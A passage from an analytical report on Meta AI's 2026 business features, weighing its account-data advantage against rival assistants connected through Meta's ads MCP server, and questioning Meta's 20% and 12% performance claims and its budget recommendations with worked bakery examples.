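| How to keep bread fresh | Slides with text | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| A sourdough loaf | Photograph | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Saturday opening hours | Photograph | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

The croissant video reached the most people and the wedding cake got the most saves, but the bread tips had the highest save rate. An assistant might advise the owner to publish more practical tips and replace photographs with videos.

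That advice could be right, but five posts are very weak evidence for it, because only one of them offered tips. The 1,000 people it reached give a fair measure of that one post, with a margin of error from about 3.2% to 5.8%. But the owner wants to know how the next tips post will do, and for that question the sample is a single post. The two videos differ from each other by a percentage point, so a second tips post could easily do much worse than the first.

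The case against photographs is also weak. There are ten possible pairs among five posts, so the two photographs would take the bottom two places one time in ten even if format made no difference. An assistant that searches several statistics for any pattern will often find one that is due to chance. The posts also differ in subject, and few people have a reason to save a notice about opening hours, whether it is a photograph or a video.

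Save rates also depend on who sees a post. Suppose only the bakery's followers saw the bread tips, while 1,000 followers and 2,000 strangers saw the croissant video. If 4.5% of the followers and 0.75% of the strangers saved the video, it would get 45 + 15 = 60 saves from 3,000 people, which is the 2.0% in the table. Followers would have saved both posts at the same rate, and the video's overall rate would be lower only because it also reached strangers. If the owner dropped videos in favour of tips, the bakery could lose potential customers.

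Settling the matter with statistics would take months. Suppose the save rates of similar posts have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.5 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the owner would need about 16 posts of each kind for a good chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between them. At five posts a month, those 32 posts would take more than six months.

The owner doesn't need that much certainty to publish three more tips, because doing so takes little effort and the owner can stop if they all do badly. Orders are a better test than saves, though, because someone who saves advice about storing bread may never buy any.

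### Comparisons with similar brands

Meta AI can also compare a business with others. EMARKETER's *Meta AI integrations give SMB advertisers a shortcut from insights to execution* reported that Meta AI uses public Facebook and Instagram content and engagement patterns from similar brands. That public data should include captions, formats, posting frequency, and likes and comments where they are visible. A brand's reach is private, so a competitor who asks about the bakery shouldn't get its reach or other private statistics.

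Without reach data, Meta AI can't calculate a competitor's save rate or how many people ignored a post. It could divide likes by followers, but that comparison can mislead. Suppose the bakery has 1,500 followers and gets 60 likes on a typical post, while a national chain has 150,000 followers and gets 1,500 likes. The bakery's rate is 4% and the chain's is 1%, but the chain still gets 25 times as many likes. Competitors may also have paid to promote some posts, which would raise likes without making the content better.

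Meta explains little about how it chooses the brands. Purva gave an example in which a business asks for a comparison with five relevant brands in the same industry, then asks what may be causing any difference and what to change. The prompt leaves the choice of brands to Meta AI, and "relevant" could mean similar in size, location, price or style. A village bakery would learn little from a comparison with five famous Paris patisseries. The owner would do better to name five bakeries of about the same size and ask Meta AI to list the posts it used.

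Meta AI's explanation for a gap is a guess. If a competitor posts more videos and gets more comments, the videos may be the reason, but so may a busier shop or a well-known baker. The comparison is more useful as a source of ideas. It might show a format that four of the five bakeries use and the owner has never tried.

### Decks, spreadsheets and recurring reports

Meta AI can turn its findings into a presentation, document or spreadsheet. Another of Meta's sample prompts, which Purva described, asks it to review 90 days of advertising, find what the strongest ad sets have in common, recommend changes for the next 30 days and put the results on three slides for the team. Getting the analysis and formatting from one request could save a small business an afternoon.

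Three slides have little room for caveats about the data. A claim such as "Videos get three times as many saves" can look convincing on a slide even if it compares only two videos with two photographs. The owner should also ask for a spreadsheet with the reach and saves for every post, which is easier to check. Meta AI may also combine the business's own information with material from the web, as Hutchinson reported, so the owner needs to know the source of each figure.

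Users can redirect Meta AI while it works, for example by asking it to cut a section or change the tone. UC Today suggested that people may trust a system more if they can correct it. But this only helps when somebody is there, and if a report runs early on Monday morning, nobody will be there to notice that it covers the wrong month.

The July features included recurring tasks. The user gives an instruction and a time once, and Meta AI repeats the task on schedule. It can also send reminders or a daily briefing that flags overlapping calendar appointments. A mistake in the instruction will affect every report, so the user should compare the first one with Instagram's own statistics before relying on later ones.

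There is little evidence about how good the advice is. Marketing-Interactive reported that early testers found the recommendations actionable because they drew on the testers' own content and results, but those comments came through Meta. Specific, actionable advice can still be wrong. Hall did not test the business advice when inspecting the Mac app.

The weekly schedule in Meta's sample prompt is a poor fit for a small account. A bakery that posts five times a month has about one new post to discuss each Monday, and its save rate will rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the owner's choices. If every report includes a recommended change, the owner may abandon ideas before testing them long enough to judge them. A weekly reminder to post and a monthly report on the results would suit the bakery better.

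## Does Meta AI know things about a business that rival assistants cannot?

Meta promoted its August tools by promising answers drawn from "the context only Meta has", such as a business's account engagement and ad performance. The Next Web agreed that this was an advantage, writing that rival chatbots can write a caption but can't see how last week's posts did on Instagram. The argument for choosing Meta AI over ChatGPT or Claude goes roughly like this:

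1. Useful marketing advice depends on data from a business's own accounts.
2. Meta AI has that data.
3. Rival assistants lack it, or need more effort to get it.
4. Meta AI uses the data well.
5. So Meta AI is the better work assistant for people who market on Facebook and Instagram.

The claim that rival assistants cannot know these things is the weakest part of the argument, because Meta opened its ad data to Claude and ChatGPT in April 2026, nearly four months before the Mac app came out. Outside software can also read a business's Facebook and Instagram statistics.

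### Why account data helps, and how much of it Meta has

Rodrigue (2026) argues in *What is a social media MCP?* that an assistant without a brand's statistics can offer only generic advice. If the bakery owner asks such an assistant when to post, it will probably suggest early morning, when people are thinking about breakfast, but the bakery's own figures might show that its followers save most posts on Sunday evenings. The point is hard to dispute, though Rodrigue was writing for Hootsuite, which sells software that supplies those statistics.

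Still, a lot of marketing work needs no statistics. An assistant can shorten a caption or draft a reply to a complaint without knowing the bakery's reach. Small accounts also post so little that their data may not support firm advice. The case for account data is stronger for ads, because the owner is deciding where to spend money and one ad can reach thousands of people in a week. But rival assistants have better access to ad data than to any other account data.

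Meta counts reach, likes and saves itself, so every other tool works from Meta's figures. Its sales data is less complete. If someone taps an Instagram ad and then buys a cake on the bakery's website, Meta relies on the bakery to report the sale. The usual methods are the Meta Pixel, a piece of code on the website, and the Conversions API, which sends the information from the business's own systems. Meta's *Signals and datasets* describes tools for checking how many of these reports arrive and how well Meta can match them to people.

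### Meta's ads connectors

On 29 April 2026, Meta released its ads AI connectors in open beta. They consist of a command-line program for more technical users and a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to outside data and tools. PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Meta had never before given outside AI systems this much access to its advertising business.

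The server gives an assistant a set of tools, each of which performs one operation, such as listing ads or changing a budget. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude*, a guide for advertisers, counted 29 tools just after launch and found that the server worked with Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The list has since grown to 88. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* groups them into seven categories and says any assistant that supports MCP can use them.

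| Category | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 7 | Ad results, trends, comparisons with similar advertisers |
| Creating and managing ads | 27 | New campaigns, audiences, promoted Instagram posts |
| Product catalogs | 31 | Adding products, changing prices |
| Sales signals | 13 | Checking the Pixel and the sales it reports |
| Experiments | 7 | Testing two ads against each other |
| Help | 2 | Finding errors, searching Meta's help articles |
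| Activity logs | 1 | Who changed what in the ad account |

One of the reporting tools compares a business's ads with benchmarks from similar advertisers. Another, according to Meta's *Comprehensive reporting*, shows which ads did best in the auction that decides which ads people see. Only Meta could compile these figures, so they fit the phrase "the context only Meta has" better than the bakery's own results do. Yet Meta supplies them to its competitors' assistants.

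Rival assistants can also do more with the data. For Meta AI, the August launch described only recommendations about ads, while Claude can create, edit and activate them. As a safeguard, new ads start paused, and Meta's *Ad creation and management* says the assistant asks for confirmation before activating one.

The command-line program does similar work through typed commands, and it suits developers who want to run the same job every night. The command `meta ads campaign list`, for instance, prints an account's campaigns. Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Ads CLI*, explain that the program can run unattended, with every confirmation prompt turned off. In one of their examples, a daily budget of 50.00 is entered as 5000. An agent that misapplied this convention could set a budget 100 times too small or too large.

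On 16 July, Meta opened the MCP server to any developer with an app registered on its platform. Until then, advertisers had mostly connected their own assistants, but now software companies could build Meta's ad tools into products their customers already used. Levitan and Patel (2026) add in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that agencies handling other businesses' data must first submit their app for review. By late September, companies could also set rules for many ad accounts at once, such as letting an agent read results but not change budgets.

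Access is still less certain than these announcements suggest. The marketing firm Navoto's guide *Meta MCP Integrations 2026* found in June 2026 that Meta had not yet enabled the server for some ad accounts. Some advertisers also worry about losing their accounts, because several reported unexplained shutdowns after connecting unapproved AI tools a couple of months before the launch. Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third-party AI tools* found no confirmed link between the tools and the shutdowns, and an official connector should be safer. But even a small chance of losing its account gives a bakery that depends on Instagram a reason to prefer Meta's own assistant.

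### How one MCP request works

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. Before MCP, a developer connecting three assistants to four services might have had to write 12 separate links. Because MCP is a common standard, each assistant and service needs to support it only once, which is seven pieces of work in total.

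Suppose the bakery owner uses Claude and wants to know which ad brought in orders most cheaply last month. The request would go like this:

1. The owner adds the address of Meta's server in Claude's settings, signs in through Facebook and chooses which business accounts to connect.
2. Claude's app asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list with the name of each tool, a description and the information it needs.
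3. The owner types the question. The model compares it with the descriptions and picks `ads_get_ad_entities`, which retrieves ads along with their results.
4. The model fills in the account, the dates and the figures it wants, and the app sends the request to Meta with the owner's access token.
5. Meta's server checks the token and returns the results. The ad for cupcake boxes cost £200 and brought in 20 orders, while the ad for wedding cakes cost £200 and brought in two.
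6. The model divides cost by orders and answers that cupcake orders cost £10 each and wedding-cake orders cost £100 each.

The owner does the first step once and can then ask as many questions as they like. The list of tools comes from the server, so Meta can add a tool without Anthropic changing Claude.

A model can still choose the wrong tool or dates, or misread correct figures. It may also lack knowledge that experienced advertisers have. For example, after a big change to an ad's budget or audience, Meta's system goes through a learning phase that typically lasts until the ad has produced about 50 results. An assistant that adjusts the budget every day could keep restarting this phase and make the ads perform worse. PPC Land reported that a Meta employee advised advertisers to remind their agents about the learning phase.

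### What outside apps can read about ordinary posts

The figures in that example come from ads. Meta's ads server offers much less about unpaid posts, which marketers call organic. It has a tool that lists a business's recent Instagram posts if they are eligible for promotion, but Meta's description of the tool doesn't mention reach or saves. Meta's *Get started* also omits the permission for Instagram statistics from its list of permissions that developers should request.

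Meta has a second server, Meta Social Technologies MCP, which was called the Developer Tools MCP until 18 August, the day before the Mac app came out. *Announcing Meta Social Technologies MCP* (Lieberman, 2026) describes it as a way for programmers to find documentation and fix apps that use Meta's services. A baker could not use it to find out which video did best, though the name might suggest otherwise.

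Yet outside programs can request organic statistics from Facebook and Instagram through the Graph API, and one independent developer, BilalTariq01, has already connected it to AI assistants. *Social Analytics MCP Server* lists statistics for individual Instagram posts, demographic breakdowns of an account's audience, and results for Facebook Pages and their posts. Conare's *Meta MCP Server* also lists newer measures, including how often people skip a reel (a short Instagram video).

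The terms are manageable for a business but awkward for a beginner. Conare's *Instagram MCP Server* requires an Instagram business account linked to a Facebook Page, a Meta developer account and an access token with permission to read statistics. That permission is available immediately, but permission to read private messages requires a review by Meta.

The owner doesn't have to program the connection, because companies such as Hootsuite sell it ready-made. Rodrigue describes asking Claude or ChatGPT for last month's five most-shared posts, which is very close to what The Next Web thought rivals couldn't do. Navoto estimates that a developer could build a basic connection in two to four hours. An owner who posts five times a month could also copy the figures from Instagram into any chatbot in a few minutes.

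The Next Web was therefore right about a newly downloaded chatbot, but not about one that the owner has connected. For organic posts, Meta AI offers easier access to statistics that other assistants can also use.

Meta's defenders could reply that Meta sets the terms of this access and could narrow them. Its MCP rules already bind both the user and the agent to its Platform Terms, which Meta says govern how they may store and share the data. A business that builds its routine around Claude and the Graph API takes a risk that a Meta AI user avoids. But Meta widened outside access during 2026. In April, it added Instagram features for measuring how content performs, which *Instagram API Updates for Partnerships, Metrics, Collaboration, and Engagement* (Mallah, 2026) announced for developers and partners.

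Meta also has a commercial reason to keep the access open, since advertisers who manage campaigns with Claude still buy ads from Meta. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at EMARKETER, told Digiday that the connectors were an opening but also "a subtle lock-in move".

### What Meta doesn't see

Even complete data from Facebook and Instagram covers only part of most businesses. Meta has no direct record of a cake ordered by phone, a video's results on TikTok or YouTube, or sales from a Google ad. If a creator's baking tutorial does badly on Instagram but brings in thousands of subscribers on YouTube, Meta AI might advise making fewer tutorials.

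The same gap can distort a budget. Suppose the bakery ran the two Instagram ads from the earlier example and also spent £200 on a Google ad for birthday cakes. The owner asks callers where they heard about the bakery and learns that the wedding-cake ad led to four phone orders. The figures are invented, and profit here is before subtracting the cost of the ad.

| Ad | Cost | Website orders | Phone orders | Profit per order | Total profit |
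|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, cupcake boxes | £200 | 20 | 0 | £12 | £240 |
| Instagram, wedding cakes | £200 | 2 | 4 | £100 | £600 |
| Google, birthday cakes | £200 | 25 | 0 | £20 | £500 |

Meta's data includes only the website orders from the first two ads. An assistant with that data would sensibly recommend moving the £200 from wedding cakes to cupcakes, because cupcake orders cost a tenth as much. Telling it how much profit each order makes wouldn't fix the advice, because website orders alone earned £240 from cupcakes and £200 from wedding cakes.

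With all the orders included, cupcakes are the worst of the three. If the extra £200 brought in another 20 cupcake orders, the bakery would gain £240 and lose £600, leaving it £360 worse off each month. Claude would make the same mistake if the owner connected it only to Meta's ad server.

Meta may also count sales that an ad didn't cause. It lets advertisers credit an ad with a sale if the buyer saw the ad within the past day, even without clicking it. A regular customer might scroll past the cupcake ad at breakfast and place the usual order at lunch, and Meta could count that order. Google could count it too if the customer also clicked a search ad, so the two companies' totals could add up to more orders than the bakery received.

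Meta offers a partial remedy in conversion lift studies, which estimate how many sales an ad caused. These studies usually withhold the ad from a random group of people and compare their purchases with everyone else's. Meta's *A/B tests and conversion lift studies* shows that outside assistants can set them up too. But the studies are of little use to a small bakery, because chance alone would often move a monthly count of 20 orders up or down by four or five, which could hide the ad's effect.

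A business can also fill the gaps by uploading records of offline sales to Meta, or by adding phone orders and Google results to a spreadsheet for Meta AI. This would correct the bakery's budget decision, as long as the owner keeps the spreadsheet up to date. But the owner could give the same spreadsheet to Claude or ChatGPT, so it doesn't give Meta AI an advantage.

Rival assistants can get some of the missing data directly. Google released an MCP server for Google Analytics in July 2025 and one for Google Ads that October, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero* (2026). *X launches MCP server* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X released one for its ads in August 2026, and MCP Directory's *AI Ad Management 2026* (2026) covers similar connections for TikTok ads. An assistant with several of these connections can compare the cost of an order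 across platforms, although each platform still uses its own method to credit sales to its ads.

In its April announcement, reprinted in Digital Terminal's *Meta Launches Ads AI Connectors for Seamless Campaign Control Without Coding*, Meta itself recommended outside AI tools for "cross-channel insights" and its own business assistant for guidance inside Ads Manager. Four months later, Meta was presenting its single-company view as the reason to choose Meta AI.

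### Whether Meta AI uses the data well

Meta should have an advantage in interpreting its own numbers. Its engineers know how Instagram defines reach, when its definitions change and which figures are estimates. They can build that knowledge into Meta AI, while an outside model has to rely on short descriptions of each tool. If this helps Meta AI avoid a bad comparison, it could be more useful than a stronger model that makes one.

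There is little evidence that Meta AI delivers this advantage. EMARKETER advised marketers to watch for overly general analysis and to check Meta's benchmarks against their own past campaigns. It also warned that following Meta's recommendations could make a brand's campaigns resemble those of other brands that use the same system. For example, if every bakery in town learns that icing videos do well and starts posting them, the videos will stop standing out. EMARKETER also raised a concern about objectivity, since Meta sells the ads its assistant gives advice about.

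The published results for outside assistants aren't much better. AdManage, an ad software company, told Meta that an assistant using the MCP server found every ad in a 270-ad account in 2.4 seconds and made five recommendations in under five seconds. These times show that the connection is fast, but not whether the recommendations were good.

Both kinds of assistant can now use the same ad data, so the owner can compare them directly. The owner could ask Meta AI and Claude the same question about the same month and check their figures against Ads Manager. The owner could also see which one asks about phone orders before recommending a change, a question that would have saved the bakery in the example £360 a month.

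### What remains exclusive to Meta

Meta holds data that no rival can get, such as what each person watches, likes and skips across its apps. Its ad system uses that kind of data to decide who sees an ad. But the answers Meta advertised in August rely on a business's own statistics and the public posts of similar brands, so choosing Meta AI doesn't give the bakery owner access to the private data. The ad system also works for the bakery whichever assistant writes the ad.

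The comparison with similar brands may be the feature most likely to be exclusive to Meta AI. Outside assistants have more limited ways to see other brands' public content, such as hashtag searches and Meta's public ad library. Meta already gives those assistants its benchmarks for paid ads.

Meta AI has only a slight price advantage. It is free up to its usage limits, but Claude's free plan also lets people connect to Meta's ad server. Jon Loomer Digital noted that free Claude users can have only one custom connector, so adding Google Ads the same way would mean swapping connectors or paying. Getting organic statistics into Claude would require a service such as Hootsuite or some technical work.

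Meta AI's remaining advantage is convenience, which matters a lot to a busy baker. It puts organic statistics, ad results and Google files in one place, with no developer account and no extra software to buy. That is a good reason for a bakery that sells mainly through Instagram to try Meta AI first. A bakery that also spends heavily on Google or TikTok ads would do better with an assistant that can compare all its ads, even if the connections take an afternoon to set up.

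## Assistants inside Facebook, Instagram and Ads Manager, and whether their advice helps

To use Meta AI for work, a business has to open it and connect its accounts. Meta has also put narrower assistants inside products that businesses and creators already use, and most of these assistants came out before the Mac app. Meta reported that businesses resolved account problems at a 20% higher rate with the assistant for advertisers, and that small advertisers who applied certain recommendations paid 12% less per result. Both figures are weaker evidence than most of the coverage suggested.

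### Which assistant does what

| Assistant | Who uses it | What it does | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI business assistant | Advertisers | Explains ad results, suggests changes, helps with account problems | US test in October 2025, worldwide beta in April 2026 |
| Business AI, now Meta Business Agent | A business's customers | Answers questions, recommends products, books appointments | United States in October 2025, worldwide in June 2026 |
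| Creator assistant | Facebook creators | Suggests posts and explains statistics | United States, Canada and India in June 2026 |
| Edits assistant | People who make short videos | Suggests video ideas based on Instagram results | Preview in June 2026 |

The Meta AI business assistant is a chat window in Ads Manager and Meta's other business tools. Advertisers can ask it about their campaigns or get help with account problems. Retail Dive's examples at the launch were a disabled account and a daily spending limit. Help with account problems could be its most useful feature, because Meta's human support is "notoriously limited", according to Social Media Today. Meta AI can now analyse campaigns too, so the two assistants overlap.

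In April 2026, Meta opened the business assistant to advertisers and agencies of all sizes. The assistant was still in beta, according to exchange4media's *Meta expands AI business assistant to global advertisers* (2026), and Meta planned to add help with planning and creating campaigns later that year.

In June 2026, Meta relaunched Business AI, its agent for answering customers, as Meta Business Agent, so the "business agent" in that month's headlines was only partly new. Windows Report's *Meta Business Agent Rolls Out Worldwide Across WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger* traced the agent to tests in India, Mexico and Brazil that began in October 2024. For some businesses, the agent also writes a morning briefing on the chats they missed overnight.

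The agent could answer a WhatsApp message about gluten-free cakes at midnight, recommend one from the bakery's catalogue and book a tasting. A wrong answer about gluten would go straight to the customer and could make them ill. Meta lets the business decide when a member of staff takes over (Meta, 2026), and questions about allergies would be a good place to start.

Since August 2026, Meta has charged $2 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, for the agent on its WhatsApp platform for businesses. Meta estimates that one reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, or four to five cents' worth. A short exchange about opening hours might take four replies and cost 16 to 20 cents. By Meta's estimate for Brazil, 1,000 replies cost $40 to $50 with its own agent, about $27 with a simpler AI system from another company and about $97 with a more capable one. The totals for other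 companies' systems include a delivery fee that Meta has charged since October, so a business that chooses a rival's AI still pays Meta for each reply. Meta said in June that smaller businesses could use the agent for free at first and that paid subscriptions would follow.

The creator assistant is part of the dashboard in Facebook's phone app. A creator can attach a post and ask why it did better than the others, when to post next or how close they are to qualifying for payments from Facebook. Meta's *Meet Creator Assistant* (2026) contrasted it with "general-purpose AI tools", which have no information about a creator's audience and need the statistics pasted in. Eleven weeks later, Meta gave its own general-purpose assistant access to the same kind of statistics, so a creator who works only on Facebook may not need both.

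Edits is Meta's free video editor and a competitor to ByteDance's CapCut. Meta previewed an assistant and a desktop version at an invitation-only event for creators in Los Angeles in June 2026. The assistant uses a creator's Instagram results to suggest ideas for new videos. At that point, only people from the event were testing it, according to The Next Web's *Meta adds an AI assistant and desktop version to its CapCut rival*. Social Media Today said the desktop version was still to come. The desktop version may help working creators more than the assistant does, because precise cuts are easier on a large screen and several other assistants already suggest ideas.

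### The Meta Small Business initiative

In an internal post on 25 March 2026, Zuckerberg announced Meta Small Business, which is a company-wide priority, not a product. He asked interested product managers, designers and engineers to get in touch. Three senior executives lead the effort, including Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product.

The stated aims are to help people start businesses and to get more of them using AI. Zuckerberg wrote that this would help people "broadly share in the prosperity created by superintelligence", an argument that also appears in the August memo. There is also a commercial reason. Zuckerberg told staff that small businesses had always made up most of Meta's business model, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Aims to Share AI Intelligence With Small Business Users*.

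OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg launches Meta Small Business* reports that more than 250 million small businesses use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. That figure describes Meta's existing audience, and many of those businesses may only have a free page or a WhatsApp number. In June, Meta counted just over a million businesses using Business Agent, one of its AI tools, or about one for every 250 in the larger figure. Meta has kept adding products for this audience, most recently Muse for Small Business, a version of its Muse agent.

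### Where the 20% and 12% figures come from

Meta published both figures together when it expanded the business assistant in April 2026. According to the first, businesses in the early beta resolved common account issues "at a 20% higher rate" with the assistant. Meta didn't say in the announcement what it compared this with, how long the comparison lasted or who decided that an issue was resolved.

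A higher resolution rate means that businesses solved more of their problems. If they used to solve 50 out of every 100, a 20% higher rate would be 60, with 40 still unsolved. *Meta AI Business Assistant Cuts Advertiser Issue Resolution Time by 20%* (Roche, 2026) turned this into a claim about speed, which Meta did not make, although the article quotes Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, giving the figure correctly.

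The people who chose the assistant may also have had easier problems. A business owner who hit a spending limit might ask a chatbot, while one whose account Meta disabled for suspected fraud might insist on talking to a person. The assistant's success rate would then look better even if it solved nothing that the old help pages couldn't.

The 12% figure probably doesn't measure the assistant's effect. Meta said that small advertisers saw a 12% decrease in cost per result after they applied recommendations from a tool called opportunity score, which are "now available" in the assistant. Meta had released opportunity score to all advertisers on 9 June 2025. PPC Land's *Meta launches opportunity score globally for all advertisers* reported at the time that, in tests, advertisers who adopted the tool's recommendations had seen a median decrease of 12%. Meta began testing the business assistant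 four months later.

Meta could have measured a new group of small advertisers in 2026 and got 12% again, but the simpler explanation is that it reused the old number. Either way, Meta credited the recommendations, which advertisers could get without the assistant. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers in its latest push* missed this distinction and said the assistant itself had helped cut costs by 12%. EMARKETER repeated the claim in August when it covered Meta AI's new connections.

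Meta had earlier given a smaller figure, a median decrease of 5% in its early tests, as quoted by Social Media Today. The list of recommendations and the mix of advertisers may both have changed before Meta arrived at 12%. Because the result can more than double for such reasons, it isn't a safe forecast for any one business.

### How opportunity score works

Opportunity score rates an ad account from 0 to 100 according to how many of Meta's recommendations the advertiser has applied. Recommendations that Meta expects to help most are worth the most points. Jon Loomer's *Opportunity Score in Meta Ads Manager* quotes an example from Meta in which an account scores 60. Merging groups of ads that compete for similar audiences might add 35 points, and letting Meta choose where the ads appear might add another 5, bringing the score to 100.

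An account with an opportunity score of 100 could still lose money. Jon Loomer's *Opportunity Score Rolls Out Globally* stresses that the score reflects whether an advertiser follows best practices, not how the ads perform. Redding (2025), in *Unlock peak performance with new opportunity score features in the Marketing API* on Meta's own developer blog, also warns that a high score doesn't guarantee results.

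Some recommendations are to add music or an AI-generated background to an ad. Others are to install the Meta Pixel, widen the audience, change a campaign's goal or raise its budget. One is to answer customers' messages within five hours, which is good advice even for a business that doesn't advertise.

### What a 12% lower cost would be worth

Suppose a bakery spends $500 on ads and gets 25 orders, so each order costs $20. If the cost per order fell 12%, to $17.60, the same $500 would bring in about 28 orders, three more than before.

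Three extra orders can change the bakery's profit a great deal. If each order earns $25 before the cost of the ads, 25 orders bring in $625 and leave $125 after the $500 ad bill, while 28 orders bring in $700 and leave $200. The 12% increase would be well worth having if the recommendations caused it.

Meta's 2025 figure was a median, so half of the advertisers who adopted the recommendations improved by 12% or less. Some may have paid more than before, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many, because the company gave only the median.

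A "result" is whatever the advertiser has told Meta to aim for, such as a sale, an enquiry or a visit to a web page. One of Meta's recommendations switches a campaign's goal to page visits. If the bakery's $500 bought 500 visits after the switch, its cost per result would fall from $20 to $1, even if it sold no extra cakes. Meta may have left such cases out of its calculation, but it hasn't said so.

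### Why advertisers who take advice may do better anyway

Meta reported results for advertisers who chose to apply its recommendations. They probably differ from advertisers who ignored the recommendations, and those differences could lower their costs even if the advice had no effect.

In an invented case with 200 small advertisers, half are attentive. They replace overused photographs and fix slow web pages, which lowers their cost per result by 12%. The other half do nothing, and their costs stay the same. The attentive advertisers are also more likely to open Ads Manager, see a recommendation and apply it, but the recommendations themselves have no effect.

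| | Attentive advertisers | Other advertisers | Median change in cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the recommendations | 80 | 20 | 12% lower |
| Ignored the recommendations | 20 | 80 | No change |

In this example, Meta could truthfully report that advertisers who adopted its useless recommendations saw a median cost decrease of 12%, while the median for everyone else was zero. Only a comparison among attentive advertisers shows that the recommendations had no effect, because the 20 who ignored them saved exactly as much as the 80 who adopted them.

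Timing can mislead in the same way. Suppose the bakery usually gets 25 orders for its $500 but gets only 20 in an unlucky month, which raises the cost per order from $20 to $25. The owner asks the business assistant for help, and it suggests adding music to the ads. The next month, orders return to 25 and the cost falls back to $20. The music appears to have cut the cost by 20%, even though the cost would have fallen without it.

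Some of Meta's recommendations make this more likely. One warns that an ad may have become more expensive than the advertiser's earlier ads because people have seen it too often. Advertisers get this warning when costs are high and so most likely to fall by themselves. The recommendation to spend more on a successful campaign would have the opposite bias, because that campaign's costs are unusually low to begin with.

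Random assignment solves all of these problems. Meta could choose by lottery which advertisers receive a recommendation, then compare everyone who received it, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. The two groups would have about the same share of attentive owners and unlucky months, so a clear difference between them would have to come from the recommendation.

Meta has properly tested at least one of its current recommendations, letting it choose where ads appear, though it ran the test itself and benefits from the advice. In an old internal study, now on the US Justice Department's website, Facebook tested whether ads did better when its system could also place them outside Facebook. Before launch, it split each campaign's budget equally between Facebook alone and the wider set of placements. The preliminary results favoured the wider set, mainly because it reached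 more people.

### Taking advice on spending from the company that sells the ads

In the first quarter of 2026, ads brought in $55 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion in revenue, or about 98%. Meta therefore has a conflict of interest when its business assistant recommends a bigger ad budget, because Meta receives the extra money whether or not the advertiser's sales rise.

The conflict is greater when the assistant advises the bakery on how much to spend, because the amount that is best for Meta may be too much for the bakery. If Meta suggests a better photograph and the budget stays at $500, Meta earns $500 either way, and the bakery gains if the ad works better. Both also gain when the assistant restores a disabled account.

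Meta's advice can be bad even when its figures are accurate. Suppose the bakery's ads are doing well at $20 an order, and Meta recommends raising the budget from $500 to $700. The first $500 has already reached the people most interested in cake, so the next $200 brings in only 7 more orders, at about $29 each.

| | Budget of $500 | Budget of $700 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 25 | 32 |
| Average cost per order | $20.00 | $21.88 |
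| Earnings at $25 per order | $625 | $800 |
| Profit after paying for ads | $125 | $100 |

The bakery pays Meta another $200 for 7 extra orders, or nearly $29 each. Each order earns $25, so the bakery loses $25 in total on the extra orders. The campaign still looks healthy because the average cost per order has barely moved and remains below $25.

Meta's own documentation, *Opportunity Score and Recommendations*, gives some support to the worry. It lists 37 types of recommendation. Two are about the size of a budget, and both advise raising it. None advises spending less or stopping. One of the two budget recommendations applies when a budget may be holding a campaign back, and the other when a campaign has a lower cost per result than similar ones. The second uses the average cost, which is the number that made the $700 budget look sensible.

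The business assistant might still tell someone to cut a budget, because it can answer in its own words and an owner can ask it directly whether an ad is worth the money. But the ready-made recommendations, which produced the 12% figure, lean towards higher spending. EMARKETER's analysis in August described Meta's new tools as meant to remove the shortages of knowledge and labour that can keep small businesses from spending or from spending efficiently. Meta gains if the bakery spends more or spends more efficiently, but the bakery gains only from the greater efficiency.

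Meta supplies more than 40 of its recommendations to outside software, along with their points and estimated benefits. A business owner who uses another company's assistant or dashboard may therefore still be seeing Meta's advice, and might mistake it for a second opinion.

### Meta's answer and the outside evidence

Meta defends its recommendations as "experimentally-proven" and able to produce statistically significant improvements. Redding explains that each recommendation comes with an estimate of how much it improved performance on average in Meta's experiments, and that its points also depend on the type of business and how the business divides its budget. Meta could also argue that it has a reason to offer advice that works, because advertisers who lose money eventually leave. The advertiser makes the final decision, since nothing changes until somebody applies the recommendation.

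The experiments are better evidence than the 12% figure, because a real experiment controls for how attentive owners are. But Meta's descriptions don't say how many advertisers were in each experiment, how long it ran or whether the extra results were sales that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Meta also has millions of advertisers, and in a very large test an improvement can be statistically significant but too small for a bakery to notice. The sample estimates in Meta's documentation are modest and stated as maximums, such as "Up to 8% lower cost per result" for a video in the right shape.

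The threat that customers will leave Meta protects small businesses less than large ones. A large retailer can measure its return on ads and move its money elsewhere. The bakery in the last table still makes $100 and may never find out that it could have made $125.

There is still little independent evidence that the assistants' advice helps. In October 2025, Adegbola wrote in *Meta unveils Business AI and new generative tools* that the value of the new tools would depend on test results. The praise in Meta's 2025 announcement came from customers Meta had selected, including a shop owner who reported "higher performance gains" without giving a number. Social Media Today cautioned that the recommendations are predictions and won't necessarily improve an ad. No outside researcher appears to have published a randomised test of opportunity score or the business assistant.

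A small business can't easily test the advice itself. The bakery could run its ads with and without a recommendation, but a 12% lower cost adds only three orders a month, which is well within normal monthly variation. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 36 months of orders under each condition, or $36,000 of advertising in total. Meta can combine thousands of small accounts and get an answer in weeks, so the owner depends on Meta for both the advice and the evidence on whether it works.

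The owner can still try new music or a second photograph without proof that it helps, since either change costs nothing extra and is easy to undo. Before accepting a bigger budget, the owner should work out what each additional order would cost and compare it with what an order earns. If the budget has already gone up, dividing last month's extra spending by the extra orders gives a rough cost per additional order.

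## Muse: Meta's agent for people and small businesses

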